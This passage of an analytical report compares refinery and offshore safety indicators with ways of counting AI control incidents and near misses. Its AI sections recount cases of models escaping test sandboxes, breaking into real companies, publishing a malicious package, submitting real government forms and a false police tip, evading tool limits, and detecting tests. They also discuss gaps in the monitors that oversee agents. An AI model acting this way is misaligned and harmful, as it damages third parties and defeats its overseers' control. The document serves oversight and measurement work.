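| Blowdown valves, which relieve pressure | 65 | 50 | 1.4% | 1% | 20 |
| Downhole safety valves, which shut off a well | 85 | 86 | 1.9% | 2% | 26 |

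Downhole safety valves meet the norm on average, but those on 26 of the 85 installations do not. Havtil calculates the average in two ways, as the share of all tests that failed and as the mean of the installations' failure shares. If one installation has 5 failures in 1,000 tests and another has 2 in 20, the first method gives 0.7% and the second gives 5.25%. The first mostly reflects the installation that tests more, while the second gives a lot of weight to an installation with few tests.

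A single year's result for one installation can mean very little. An installation that tests 27 deluge valves and finds one failure has a failure share of 3.7%, well above the norm. If every installation ran 27 tests and each test had a 1% chance of failing, about 17 of the 73 installations would exceed the norm in any year by chance. The averages for 2005–2025 are better evidence of lasting differences, and 24 installations have an average above the norm for deluge valves.

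Norway had already been collecting barrier test data for ten years when Keim defended API's omission of Tiers 3 and 4 in 2012. It compares one type of component at a time and divides the number of failures by the number of tests, which avoids much of the problem of differing plants. This does not solve the harder problem of comparing how often safety systems operate in real emergencies.

Maintenance records, which RNNP added in 2009, show whether companies are keeping up with work on their equipment. The backlog of preventive maintenance on fixed installations nearly doubled in 2025 and was the highest since at least 2015. The backlog of safety-critical work fell somewhat, so the total may overstate the danger. Reported outstanding repairs also rose, mainly because one operator had begun to report more kinds of fault.

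Every two years, the regulator surveys everyone who works offshore during a roughly six-week period. The questionnaire asks about working conditions, health and fear of particular accidents. It also includes 39 statements on safety, one of which is about pressure not to report incidents. *Major hazard risk indicators for monitoring of trends* (Vinnem, Aven and colleagues, 2006) gave such evidence about as much importance as the statistics. Interviews, audits and accident investigations supplement the survey.

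In 2025, 6,349 people replied to the survey, which the regulator estimates from hours worked was 25.7% of the workforce. Contractors' employees were somewhat under-represented. Vinnem suspects that few temporary workers reply or get the chance to, which is a serious gap if their experiences of safety differ. The mix of respondents has stayed fairly stable, so the survey probably measures changes in workers' views better than the exact share who hold a view.

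The survey is most useful where it can be compared with the other data. Havtil reports that more than 40% of respondents believed inadequate maintenance had made their workplace less safe. Of all the safety statements, this one drew the most negative answers, although they had improved since 2023. Workers on production installations were more negative than those on mobile rigs. Together with the growing backlog, these answers are a reason to examine maintenance more closely, even in a year when the accident indicator improved.

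The regulator does not merge these measures into one score because they describe different things. Vinnem would like it to do so, and to publish results for each of the larger companies. A master's thesis, *Development of a New Total Risk Indicator* (2016), also proposed combining incidents, barrier tests and survey answers, partly because falling incident numbers had left less data. A combined score would draw on much more data, but someone would have to decide how many failed valves equal one gas leak. Vinnem concedes that the score would depend on these weights and be harder to explain.

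Vinnem believes that no other country publishes a yearly report this broad. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has kept a database of offshore oil and gas releases since 1992, but releases are only one part of what RNNP covers.

### The fall in incidents and the plateau since 2013

In the first years after 2000, Norway had around 100 precursor events a year, with a peak of 120 in 2002. The number was below 40 by 2013 and has remained below 40 since. It dropped to 26 in 2023, then returned to 32 in 2024 and 2025. The regulator's press release gives 34 for 2025, without explaining the difference. Leaks above 0.1 kg per second fell from about 40 a year to six in 2012. There were five in 2025, all in the smallest size class.

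To avoid reading too much into one year, the regulator assumes that events occur at random around the average of earlier years and calculates a range that should contain the new figure 90% of the time. If the average is 36, the range runs from about 26 to 46. The low figure for 2023 was therefore at the edge of what chance would produce, and the rebound suggests that it was mostly luck.

Vinnem links the plateau to the fall in oil prices, which he dates to 2013 or 2014. Suppliers had to renegotiate their contracts, and the consultancy Safetec concluded in a study that the worse terms would increase risk. Vinnem acknowledges that nobody has established a causal link. Oil still cost more than $100 a barrel in mid-2014, after the improvement had stopped, so lower prices might explain why progress did not resume but not why it stopped.

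He also relays several hypotheses from the researcher Rolf Bye. One is that Equinor, the dominant operator, has less to fear than its rivals from neglecting safety work and can press its suppliers harder. Another is that companies expecting the industry to wind down see less to lose. The claim about Equinor can't be tested with the published RNNP data, because the regulator has released company-level figures only for leaks, with company names replaced by codes that it shares with each company but not with the public.

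Part of the explanation may be that few events are left to prevent. With five leaks a year, chance typically moves the count by about two, so a real improvement of 20% could go unnoticed for years. But small numbers can't fully explain the lack of progress, because barrier tests produce tens of thousands of results a year, and Vinnem finds that the overall share above the industry norms was also flat over the decade to 2023.

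The earlier fall was large and probably real, since leaks, serious injuries and precursor events all declined. RNNP's contribution is much harder to determine. Vinnem credits the pilot report with starting the process that reduced accidents. But in the same period, the government adopted the goal of leading the world in offshore safety, regulations required companies to improve continuously, and Norway funded a large programme of safety research. Incidents had also risen between 1996 and 2000, so some of the later decline may have been a return to more normal levels. As with API's scheme, there is no good comparison group, because RNNP covered the whole Norwegian industry from the start.

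## What AI developers could count in the same way

Two refineries can compare their releases because API decided in advance what counts as a release, how large it has to be, and where one event ends and the next begins. AI developers have no such rule. Three US agencies have defined two kinds of event that developers could count, but people who carefully applied those definitions to the incidents of 2026 could still reach very different totals.

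### What a countable event needs

A counting rule needs a boundary, so that every company looks for the same kind of event in the same activities. It also needs a severity threshold, or one company will record trivial events that another ignores.

One cause can have many effects, which is easy to overlook when counting events. API counts a fatal explosion as one event, however many people it kills or vessels it breaks. If each death or broken vessel could be counted as a separate event, the total would depend on who did the counting.

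Refinery staff can estimate how much gasoline leaked without knowing what anyone intended. AI developers can often easily establish what an agent did from the transcripts they keep, but deciding whether the action was out of bounds is harder because it depends on what the operator wanted and how clearly the operator said so.

### The federal definitions

The closest thing to a shared boundary is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary guidance that the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) published in October 2026. It calls advanced AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term.

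Under the guidance, a control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits set by their operator. The limits can be explicit or implicit, but they must be meant to define the task or maintain human oversight. An incident counts whether it happens during development, testing or use, and whether or not it affects anyone outside. A control near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

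"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. The guidance treats an action as instructed if it results from commands someone hid in a web page for an agent to follow (a prompt injection) or from a hidden trigger someone deliberately built into a model. The agencies wanted to separate control incidents from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system is the target of the trouble rather than its source. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, notes that the two can produce similar headlines, although only cybersecurity incidents involve someone trying to make the system misbehave.

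Excluding successful attacks also makes companies' counts easier to compare. The number of these attacks depends partly on how many attackers a company attracts, so including them would make a popular product look worse than an obscure one. However, staff have to establish the cause of an event before they can classify it. Cases where an agent obeys a malicious command and then goes further than the attacker asked are hard to classify.

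The definition does not require harm. An earlier working definition of an AI-induced incident, in slides NIST presented at a workshop in May, required the system to have caused harm and also covered misuse by criminals. Dropping the harm requirement makes the count less dependent on luck, since the same action can cause harm on one website and none on another.

The weakest part is the severity threshold, which is only the word "significant". The agencies leave severity scores to future work and advise each organisation to set its own criteria in the meantime. Two developers could both follow the guidance and use different thresholds, whereas refineries share the thresholds, in kilograms, that API sets for a Tier 1 event.

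### The incidents of 2026

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They then entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. This is a clear control incident because the isolation was a security measure and the models broke it. Other rules use different criteria. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

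The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. The review found three incidents, and in August the company found a fourth in transcripts the first search had missed. In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. The prompts said it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in environments built by an outside partner had left the connection open.

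- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It did so in four separate runs, which obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public registry for Python software. In about an hour, 15 real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems.
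- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January after it was unable to abort its task.

The federal definition probably covers all four. It includes implicit limits, and the guidance gives exploiting a misconfiguration caused by human error as an example of what a control incident could involve. Someone counting strictly could still object, because Anthropic had told the models to attack, none of the prompts listed which systems were in scope, and a statement that the internet is unavailable is not a rule against using it. Future cases should be easier to classify, because Anthropic now asks its testing partners to state what is in scope and to phrase boundaries as instructions.

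Anthropic's view of these incidents changed within six weeks. In July it judged them closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. In September it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. Under a definition based on what a model believed or wanted, the count could have changed between the two reports. The federal definition is based on what the agent did and which limit it broke, which investigators can establish much sooner.

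Two other Anthropic cases involved public websites. In one, a model that Anthropic was testing had to fill in a practice copy of a government form. According to Hoefer, the copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, report that the model filed one visa application in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. A harm threshold would probably exclude this case, but the federal definition seems to include it because the model left the practice environment and used a live government process.

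The other is harder to classify. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide to a website that collects information for the Philadelphia police. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the model presented itself as someone who might know about the case. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's task was to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Someone counting incidents could reasonably treat submitting the form as an example task, and therefore as instructed, or decide that any operator implicitly forbids false reports to the police. The second reading seems better, but the guidance does not specify how obvious an implicit limit has to be.

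Whether the tip counts as "significant" also depends on the threshold. Bonifacic (2026), in *An Anthropic model submitted a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police*, writes that it does not seem to have diverted police resources, so a threshold based on wasted police time would exclude it. It would count if the threshold were based on deceiving a public authority.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also covers milder actions. Claude got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits in its web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged that the cases in this report had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the break-ins. Evading the tool's limits still broke a control, so one developer might record every instance and another none.

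An OpenAI agent also breached an Australian Medicare portal, and OpenAI has published 19 cases in total. The Medicare breach would meet any threshold based on access to outside systems. The total is harder to use because OpenAI decided what to write up as a case.

### One event or twenty

The federal definition allows several agents to take part in one incident but does not specify when a series of actions counts as several incidents. The visa applications could count as one incident because one failure set them off, two because they came in May and August, or twenty because the model submitted twenty forms. The break-ins raise the same problem. The table applies three possible rules to the two episodes and the false tip.

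| Counting rule | Visa applications | Break-ins during tests | False tip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One event per underlying fault | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| One event per separate episode | 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| One event per form submitted or test run | 20 | 7 | 1 | 28 |

The highest total is more than nine times the lowest, and the total in every row is defensible. The range would be even wider if each of the 15 systems that installed the malicious package were counted separately.

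Grouping incidents by fault lets companies lower their counts with vague explanations. A company that blames "inadequate monitoring" could report a year of incidents as one event, and a fault that lasts for months would count the same as one that staff fix within an hour. Counting every action can inflate the total, because software can repeat an action thousands of times. The research model's 9,000 scans would far outnumber everything else in the industry's total.

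A rule closer to API's would count one event for each fault at each outside organisation, and record the number of runs and actions as part of the event's severity. The visa applications would then count as one event of size 20. The rule could also count a new event if the same thing happens again after the company has detected the fault, so that leaving it unfixed raises the count. Some cases would still be hard to classify, such as the unintended victims of the package, and a collector would need to publish worked examples, as API does.

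Developers would also have to agree on who should report an incident when one organisation made the model and another was operating it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a further incident, which the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported on 4 August. During the institute's own tests, Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet, which the institute had deliberately let it access. Anthropic made the model, but the institute was operating it. If only operators report, a scheme limited to developers would miss the incident, and if both report, the total would include it twice.

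This problem is much larger with agents that customers run, since a developer may never learn what happened on a customer's systems. A first shared count would be more reliable if it covered only agents run by the developer or by testers working for it. It would still include the four break-ins, because the partner was testing Anthropic's models on Anthropic's behalf.

### Why near misses are harder to compare

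The definition of a near miss is even less precise. In its first review, Anthropic found no break-in in about 141,000 runs that could have reached the internet, but each might have carried a foreseeable risk of one. One person could count 141,000 near misses, another could count a single misconfiguration, and a third could exclude runs in which the model never tried to connect.

Better safeguards can also raise the count. After the July incidents, Anthropic built a classifier to detect attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When it flags one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. Every block is arguably a near miss, so a developer with a sensitive classifier would report more near misses than a developer with no classifier. API raised the same difficulty about counting how often relief valves open.

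Some events could be counted as either control incidents or near misses. Anthropic found that models had used misconfigurations in its isolated test environments, although none of these cases compromised an outside system. Someone who treats the isolation as a limit set by the operator could record a control incident, while someone who looks for an actual escape would record a near miss. Written accounts of such cases would help other developers check their own environments, but the number of cases would be of little use in judging which developer is safer.

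### Indicators of how well the safeguards work

Since serious events are few, measures of the safeguards could provide more data. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, proposes judging incident response by observability and controllability, which roughly mean whether people can see what a system is doing and whether they can contain it. Developers would need to turn such qualities into numbers. These four are plausible candidates:

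| Indicator | Formula | Comparable across companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of agent activity monitored | Hours of agent activity that a monitor checked ÷ all hours of agent activity | Only with a shared definition of monitoring |
| Time from event to detection | Date the developer identified the event − date it began | Partly, if developers also report how they found it |
| Time from detection to notification | Date the affected party received notice − date the developer identified the event | Yes, with agreed start and end points |
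| Share of safeguard tests failed | Failed tests ÷ tests run | Only if developers run the same tests |

**Monitoring.** The share of agent activity that a developer monitors depends heavily on whether it is measured in runs or hours. Suppose a developer monitors 9,900 runs that last a minute each but not 100 runs that last 20 hours each. It has monitored 99% of its runs but only about 8% of its agents' hours. Long runs matter because each run in Anthropic's four incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

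"Monitored" also has many meanings. Anthropic admits that before July it generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact. Its later search covered about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The monitored share could be 100% if a simple scan counts as monitoring, or about 2% if a model must read the transcript. Monitoring that can stop an agent before it acts should have a separate line, because neither figure covers it. Official guidance may eventually help, but in November NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed monitoring and evidence collection as future work.

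**Detection.** In 2026, Anthropic took about ten weeks to detect the false tip, around four months to detect the visa application from May, and about seven months to detect the break-in from January. These delays are long, but they are known only because Anthropic searched its old transcripts. A developer that never did so would leave such events out and report a shorter average. Developers should therefore report the average with the number of events it covers and how they found each one, whether through live monitoring, a later search or an outside complaint.

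The time between identifying an incident and notifying an outside party is the easiest interval to compare, because it requires no knowledge of how a developer's systems work and the recipient can confirm the date of the notice. Anthropic identified the first three break-ins on 24 July and sent notices three days later, on 27 July. It identified the visa applications in late September and told the State Department on 8 October.

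Both dates still need definitions. When Anthropic published its report in July, it had reached only two of the three affected organisations, so the interval for the third depends on whether sending a notice counts as notification. The start date is also debatable, because staff saw transcripts suggesting internet access a day before they had identified all three incidents. The police criticised a delay of about two months over the false tip, and most of that delay came before detection. A single figure for the time from event to notification would not show how much of the delay came before detection and how much came after.

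A shorter reporting time is also not always better. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, warns against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. Anthropic's first report was quick, but it missed an incident and made claims about the models' beliefs that the company later said were too strong. A collector could measure the time to a first notice and let developers correct the details afterwards.

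**Safeguard tests** could be reported as the share that fail, as Norway does for safety equipment on its platforms. The results would be harder to compare, because a gas detector does much the same job on every platform, while AI developers build their monitors differently and write their own tests. Anthropic ran several of its safeguards against the three break-ins it had studied in depth. The cybersecurity classifiers that ship with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and the classifiers that block dangerous autonomous actions in some of its products would have blocked two. New monitors that read a model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

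A failure rate of one in three means very little when it comes from only three tests. The rate would mean more if every developer ran the same few hundred simulated incidents through its monitors. An independent body would have to write the incidents, keep them out of training data, and replace them as models improve, though replacing them would make it harder to follow the trend over time.

A shared test could also cover the models themselves. In Anthropic's simulation of the package incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a large enough difference to be useful. However, the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the rates may not carry over to real systems.

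Other measures depend so much on internal design that they belong in the equivalent of API's Tier 4. During a freeze in April, for example, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its production training environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards a model could earn by cheating. Another developer could report 2% because its environments are better or because its reviewers are less strict. Anthropic can still learn from whether its own share falls, if it keeps the same criteria.

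Changes in evaluation design can also affect the event count. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has cut live web access for internal evaluations. Fewer models will then submit real forms, even if they are no better at recognising that they shouldn't.

### What existing scorecards measure

Outsiders already compare AI developers, but they grade practices and disclosures rather than count events. For the AI Safety Index, from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, outside experts grade companies on areas such as risk assessment, safety planning and governance, relying largely on published documents and companies' survey answers. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, gives developers points for disclosing particular facts, such as where training data came from and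 how they test for risks.

Both are closer to an audit of policies and openness than to API's rates, because neither divides a complete count of incidents by an amount of activity. Two developers that publish the same policies could get identical transparency scores even if one has three control incidents in a year and the other has thirty. A developer that starts to publish its incidents could earn a better score for openness in the same year that its known incidents rise.

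## Turning counts into rates when there are few developers

Suppose the developers agreed on one definition of a control incident and each reported its total for the year. A developer with twelve incidents might still be more careful than one with three if it ran ten times as many agents. To compare them, a collector has to divide each count by a measure of exposure, such as the number of agents run. With only a handful of developers and a few incidents each, the collector also has to estimate how much of any difference is due to chance.

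### Choosing what to divide by

Refineries divide incident counts by hours worked, largely because companies already had that number and it bore some relation to harm. The American Petroleum Institute (API) also considered the Dow Fire and Explosion Index, which scores how dangerous a process unit is, but rejected it. Wang, Mentzer and colleagues (2013) explored dividing by measures tied to the chemical process instead of hours worked in *Normalization of process safety lagging metrics*.

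AI developers have no ready-made number of this kind. The hours their employees work would be easy to collect but almost meaningless, since one engineer can start a thousand agents in an afternoon. The table lists six alternatives. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

| Measure | What it tracks | How a developer could inflate it | What it could reveal to rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
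| Agent-hours | How long agents are active | Leave agents running with little to do | How far the company has automated its own work |
| Tokens generated | How much the models write | Let models reason at greater length | Computing costs and, for products, sales |
| Tasks completed | How much work agents finish | Split one job into many small ones | Demand for each product |
| Training compute | The scale of model development | Include failed and abandoned training runs | The size and timing of the next model |
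| Test runs | How often agents face a test | Run many short, harmless tests | Fairly little |
| Monitored hours | How long someone could have noticed an incident | Count a crude scan as monitoring | Where monitoring is thin |

Agent-hours come closest to hours worked, because an agent can only break a limit while it is running. But if faster chips halve the time an agent needs for a job and it makes the same mistakes, its rate per hour doubles. Dividing by tokens removes the effect of speed, but a model that writes twice as much reasoning before each action will look half as dangerous. Tasks are an even less consistent unit, because one task might be a single short answer, while each run in Anthropic's four break-ins took ten hours or more.

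Training compute is the worst denominator. It might work for incidents during training, but a developer that trained one enormous model and ran few agents with it would get a misleadingly low rate for all other incidents.

Test runs are easy to count. The three incidents in Anthropic's first review come to about 21 per million runs that could have reached the internet, but including runs with no route to the internet would have lowered that rate without making any run safer. Agent-hours have the same weakness, because an hour spent summarising documents in a sealed environment adds to the total with almost no risk of a break-in. A collector could reduce the problem by asking for hours in a few classes, such as agents with no outside access, agents with internet access, and agents that hold working passwords.

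Tests and ordinary use also need separate rates. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits as different kinds of evidence, each with its own gaps. A model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

With any measure of exposure, a rate can improve while the number of incidents grows. If a developer triples its agent-hours and its incidents double, its rate falls by a third. Readers therefore need the count as well as the rate, but if a collector publishes both, anyone can divide the count by the rate to work out the exposure. That could matter a lot for a developer's agent-hours or tokens, though it matters little for refineries, where hours worked are not much of a secret.

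### How the choice can reverse a ranking

The two developers in this table are invented.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents found | 6 | 9 |
| Agent-hours | 2 million | 6 million |
| Monitored hours | 2 million | 1 million |
| Incidents per million agent-hours | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Incidents per million monitored hours | 3.0 | 9.0 |

B's incident rate is half of A's per agent-hour but three times A's per monitored hour. B found all nine of its incidents in the one million hours it monitored, so its lower rate per agent-hour depends on assuming that no incidents occurred in the other five million.

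The higher rate may also be unfair to B. If the unmonitored hours had the same incident rate as the monitored ones, B had 54 incidents in total. But a sensible developer monitors its riskiest agents first, so the unmonitored hours may have had fewer incidents than that implies. B would match A's rate with 18 incidents in total, if nine more occurred in the unmonitored hours, a rate of 1.8 per million. So B is safer than A only if its unmonitored agents cause incidents less than a fifth as often as its monitored ones.

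Dividing by all agent-hours also rewards a developer for not monitoring. If B switched off its monitors, its reported incident rate might fall to zero. Dividing by monitored hours removes that reward, although B could still lower its rate by extending its monitoring to harmless work.

If B keeps transcripts, it could review 500,000 of its unmonitored hours, chosen at random. If incidents were as frequent there as in the monitored hours, B should find four or five, and the chance of finding none would be about 1%. Finding none would therefore show that the unmonitored hours are safer than the monitored ones, but not that B is safer than A. For 95% confidence that the rate in the unmonitored hours is below 1.8 per million, B would have to review about 1.7 million of them and find no incidents. A refinery can't check its unmonitored hours this way, because nobody can go back and measure a leak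 that no instrument recorded.

Even the number of monitored hours can be uncertain. In July and August 2026, one researcher from the evaluation nonprofit METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal agents. One of their main aims was to estimate what share of agent activity the system covered (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*). They could read OpenAI's code and interviewed about a dozen of its staff. They estimated that the system covered roughly 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring*). For a given number of incidents, the rate per unit of monitored activity would be 25% higher if coverage were 75% than if it were 94%. The estimate is for the system as of 21 July,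 and OpenAI was already expanding it.

The total also depends on which kinds of monitoring count. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with four automated layers before any human responds. The first uses probes to look for warning signs in a model's internal activity, the second uses a model as a reviewer, and the last two investigate. A collector would have to decide whether an hour covered only by the probes counts as monitored.

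### How much of a difference is luck

An ideal exposure measure would still leave the problem of small numbers. The usual tool for rare events is the Poisson distribution. If events occur independently and the average is λ per year, the chance of exactly k events in a year is:

P(k) = e^−λ × λ^k / k!

A developer that averages four incidents a year will have eight or more in about 5% of years, even if its safety doesn't change. If ten developers all had that average, the chance that at least one would report eight or more in a given year would be about 40%. That developer would probably be questioned about its count, even though it had done nothing different from the others.

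Comparing two developers is harder because luck affects both counts. Suppose one reports four incidents and another reports eight, with equal exposure. If their true rates are the same, each of the twelve incidents was equally likely to happen at either developer, like a coin toss. Twelve tosses split at least as unevenly as eight to four about 39% of the time (a two-sided p-value of 0.39), so these counts are very weak evidence that the developers differ. A two-to-one ratio becomes statistically significant at the usual 5% level only when the counts reach about 14 and 28.

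If developers A and B had the same true rate per agent-hour, a gap as unlikely as B's apparent advantage would arise about 23% of the time. B's disadvantage per monitored hour is better supported but still borderline, since a gap that unlikely would arise about 5% of the time if their true rates per monitored hour were equal.

Real counts could easily be this small. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* appeared in September 2026 with six reports of concerning model behaviour from the previous six months. OpenAI chose those cases, so they are not a complete count. If six were the complete count, the underlying average could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 13 per half-year.

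Counts of AI incidents may also vary more than the Poisson distribution predicts, because one fault can cause several incidents. A misconfiguration in one partner's test environments contributed to more than one of Anthropic's break-ins. Suppose a developer has an average of four faults a year and each causes three incidents. The yearly count would typically differ from its average of twelve by about six, compared with 3.5 if the incidents were independent. Counting faults instead of incidents would avoid this problem, but would leave only about four events a year to analyse.

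### What the CSB found about single refineries

The CSB had the same worry about API RP 754, and hired a statistician to estimate the power of Tier 1 and Tier 2 counts, meaning the probability of detecting a real change. According to Gomez, who presented the results in 2012, a refinery with a workforce of 2,000 would have one or two Tier 1 events a year. Assuming that contractors made up half the workforce, about 80% of US refineries had fewer than 1,000 employees. Many sites therefore had too few events to detect anything smaller than a doubling of the yearly rate.

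A single year's count may not reveal even a doubling of the underlying rate. Suppose a refinery averages 1.5 Tier 1 events a year. To keep false alarms below 5%, its managers should react only to a year with five or more. If the true rate doubled to three, they would see five or more in only 18% of years, so they would usually miss the change.

The CSB board thought the counts were probably too small even for "many or possibly most companies", and criticised the standard for not addressing statistical power at all. Gomez thought the counts might still be useful for national trends. A frontier developer with four incidents a year would be in much the same position as a very large refinery, but the AI industry has far fewer companies whose counts could be combined. Five such developers would together have about 20 incidents a year, and that total would typically vary by 22% by chance. An industry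 total could therefore show a doubling from one year to the next, but not a modest improvement.

Injury rates in construction have the same problem, although injuries are much more common than Tier 1 events. In *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020) analysed fifteen years of monthly data from ten construction organisations. They estimated that 96–98% of the variation in recordable injury rates was random. They needed at least 100 months of past data to predict later rates reasonably well.

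In an example from Hallowell and colleagues, one company has 7 injuries in 980,000 hours of work and another has 24 in 6 million. The rates are 1.4 and 0.8 per 200,000 hours, so the larger company seems much safer. But the plausible range is 0.69 to 2.95 for the smaller company and 0.54 to 1.19 for the larger, so the data can't reliably show which is safer. To justify reporting a rate of 1.0 to one decimal place, a company would need about 300 million hours, more than the whole workforce in API's refinery survey logs in a year. Hallowell and colleagues recommend publishing each rate with its range. An AI scheme could easily do the same, which would discourage readers from ranking developers on differences that may be due to chance.

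### Ways to cope with small numbers

Averaging over several years, as API does, works best when what is measured changes slowly. Refineries run for decades with much the same equipment. Anthropic's incidents in 2026 involved Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, among others, so a five-year average would mostly describe models no longer in use.

Averaging over one model's time in service leaves too little data. Suppose a developer has four incidents a year and replaces its main model every four months. Each model then averages 1.3 incidents, and four or more would occur by chance just under 5% of the time. If the next model is three times as prone to incidents, it will average four but reach four or more only 57% of the time. A developer that used four incidents as its threshold would therefore miss a tripling of the rate almost half the time, and it would have replaced the model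 before it had enough data.

Severity weights like those of API and Norway make the small-numbers problem worse. Suppose a developer averages eight minor incidents a year, worth 1 point each, and one grave incident worth 27. Its average score is 35 points, but chance typically moves the score by about 27 points, or 78%, while the plain count of nine events varies by only about 33%. The weighted score is as erratic as a count of fewer than two events, because it depends mostly on whether the grave incident happens that year. Weights are still useful for describing what happened.

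Comparing a developer with its own past avoids some of the difficulties of comparing companies. The developer can keep the same definitions and exposure measure, and it can publish an index that starts at 100 without revealing its agent-hours. Chance matters just as much, however, so a rise from four incidents to eight at one company is as inconclusive as the same difference between two companies. Changes in monitoring can also affect the comparison. A developer that goes from monitoring half its activity to all of it may find twice as many incidents even if its agents behave exactly as before.

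Developers can partly solve this problem with old transcripts. When a developer introduces a better monitor, it can run the monitor on a sample of last year's transcripts and recalculate last year's rate, much as Norway's regulator applied its new weights to earlier years. Anthropic's 2026 searches of its past transcripts show that this is feasible on a large scale. Developers would have to keep a representative sample of transcripts, or the recalculated rate could be misleading.

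**Counting lesser events** is the only one of these remedies that adds data quickly. In API's figures for 2024, adding Tier 2 events to Tier 1 events reduces the typical effect of chance from about 11% to about 6%. A developer with four serious incidents might have forty minor ones, and if a rival with equal exposure had eighty minor ones, chance would be very unlikely to explain the difference. But the larger counts would help estimate the risk of a serious incident only if minor and serious incidents are related.

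### Whether minor events predict serious ones

Process safety specialists often assume that minor and serious events are related. AIChE (2016), the American professional body for chemical engineers, describes the four tiers as a pyramid and suggests that more frequent minor events might mean that a serious one is imminent. The idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who proposed in the 1930s that there are 300 near misses and 29 minor injuries for every major injury. If the ratio were fixed, a company could estimate its risk of a disaster by counting near misses.

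In *Linking OII and RMP\*Info Data* (2007), Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues tested a version of this at 1,086 US facilities that handled hazardous chemicals. They matched each facility's rate of work injuries and illnesses from 1996 to 2000 with the chemical accidents it had reported to the Environmental Protection Agency. They looked separately at accidents that injured someone and at accidents that caused a death, an evacuation, environmental damage or at least $100,000 of property damage.

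Before any adjustment, facilities with an accident of the second kind had injury rates 24% lower than the others. This was because injury rates tended to be high at places such as poultry plants, which held relatively little dangerous material, and low at petrochemical plants, which held a lot. After adjusting for the quantity and danger of the chemicals on each site, Elliott and colleagues found no statistically significant link between injury rates and either kind of accident. Facilities with very high injury rates, above 10 per 100 workers a year, may have had more accidents that injured people, but the difference could have been chance.

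This is good evidence against treating a low injury rate as reassurance, and it fits what happened at Texas City. It is weaker evidence that no link exists, because only 53 of the facilities had an accident of the second kind. It is also little help in judging whether small leaks predict large ones, since both may come from the same corroded pipe. Hallowell and colleagues also found no association between injury rates and deaths in construction, and concluded that injuries and deaths happen for different reasons.

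Evidence from mining is more favourable. ISHN's *The safety triangle* reports on a study by the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, which found that less severe events at a mine help predict a later fatal event there. Patrick Yorio, the study's lead author, calls the triangle useful but complicated. So minor events can help predict serious ones, but how well they do so seems to depend on the industry and on which events people count.

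For AI, this suggests grouping incidents by how they came about. An agent that gets around a limit in its web tool and an agent that breaks out of a sealed test environment have both defeated a control that stood between them and their task, so frequent small evasions might warn of a larger one. We have less reason to expect such a link between breakouts and mistakes like sending a practice form to the wrong address. As with the poultry plants, a developer whose agents mostly edit documents may have many slips but little potential for disaster, while the reverse may be true of one that tests hacking skills. Anyone looking for a link between small and large incidents would therefore have to compare agents with similar access.

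AI developers can also put several models through thousands of simulated tasks, whereas refinery operators can't repeatedly overfill a tower to see how often it explodes. Developers can then check whether the models that evade small limits most often also break out most often when they have the chance. Anthropic's simulation of the malicious package incident suggests that models already differ enough for this comparison to work.

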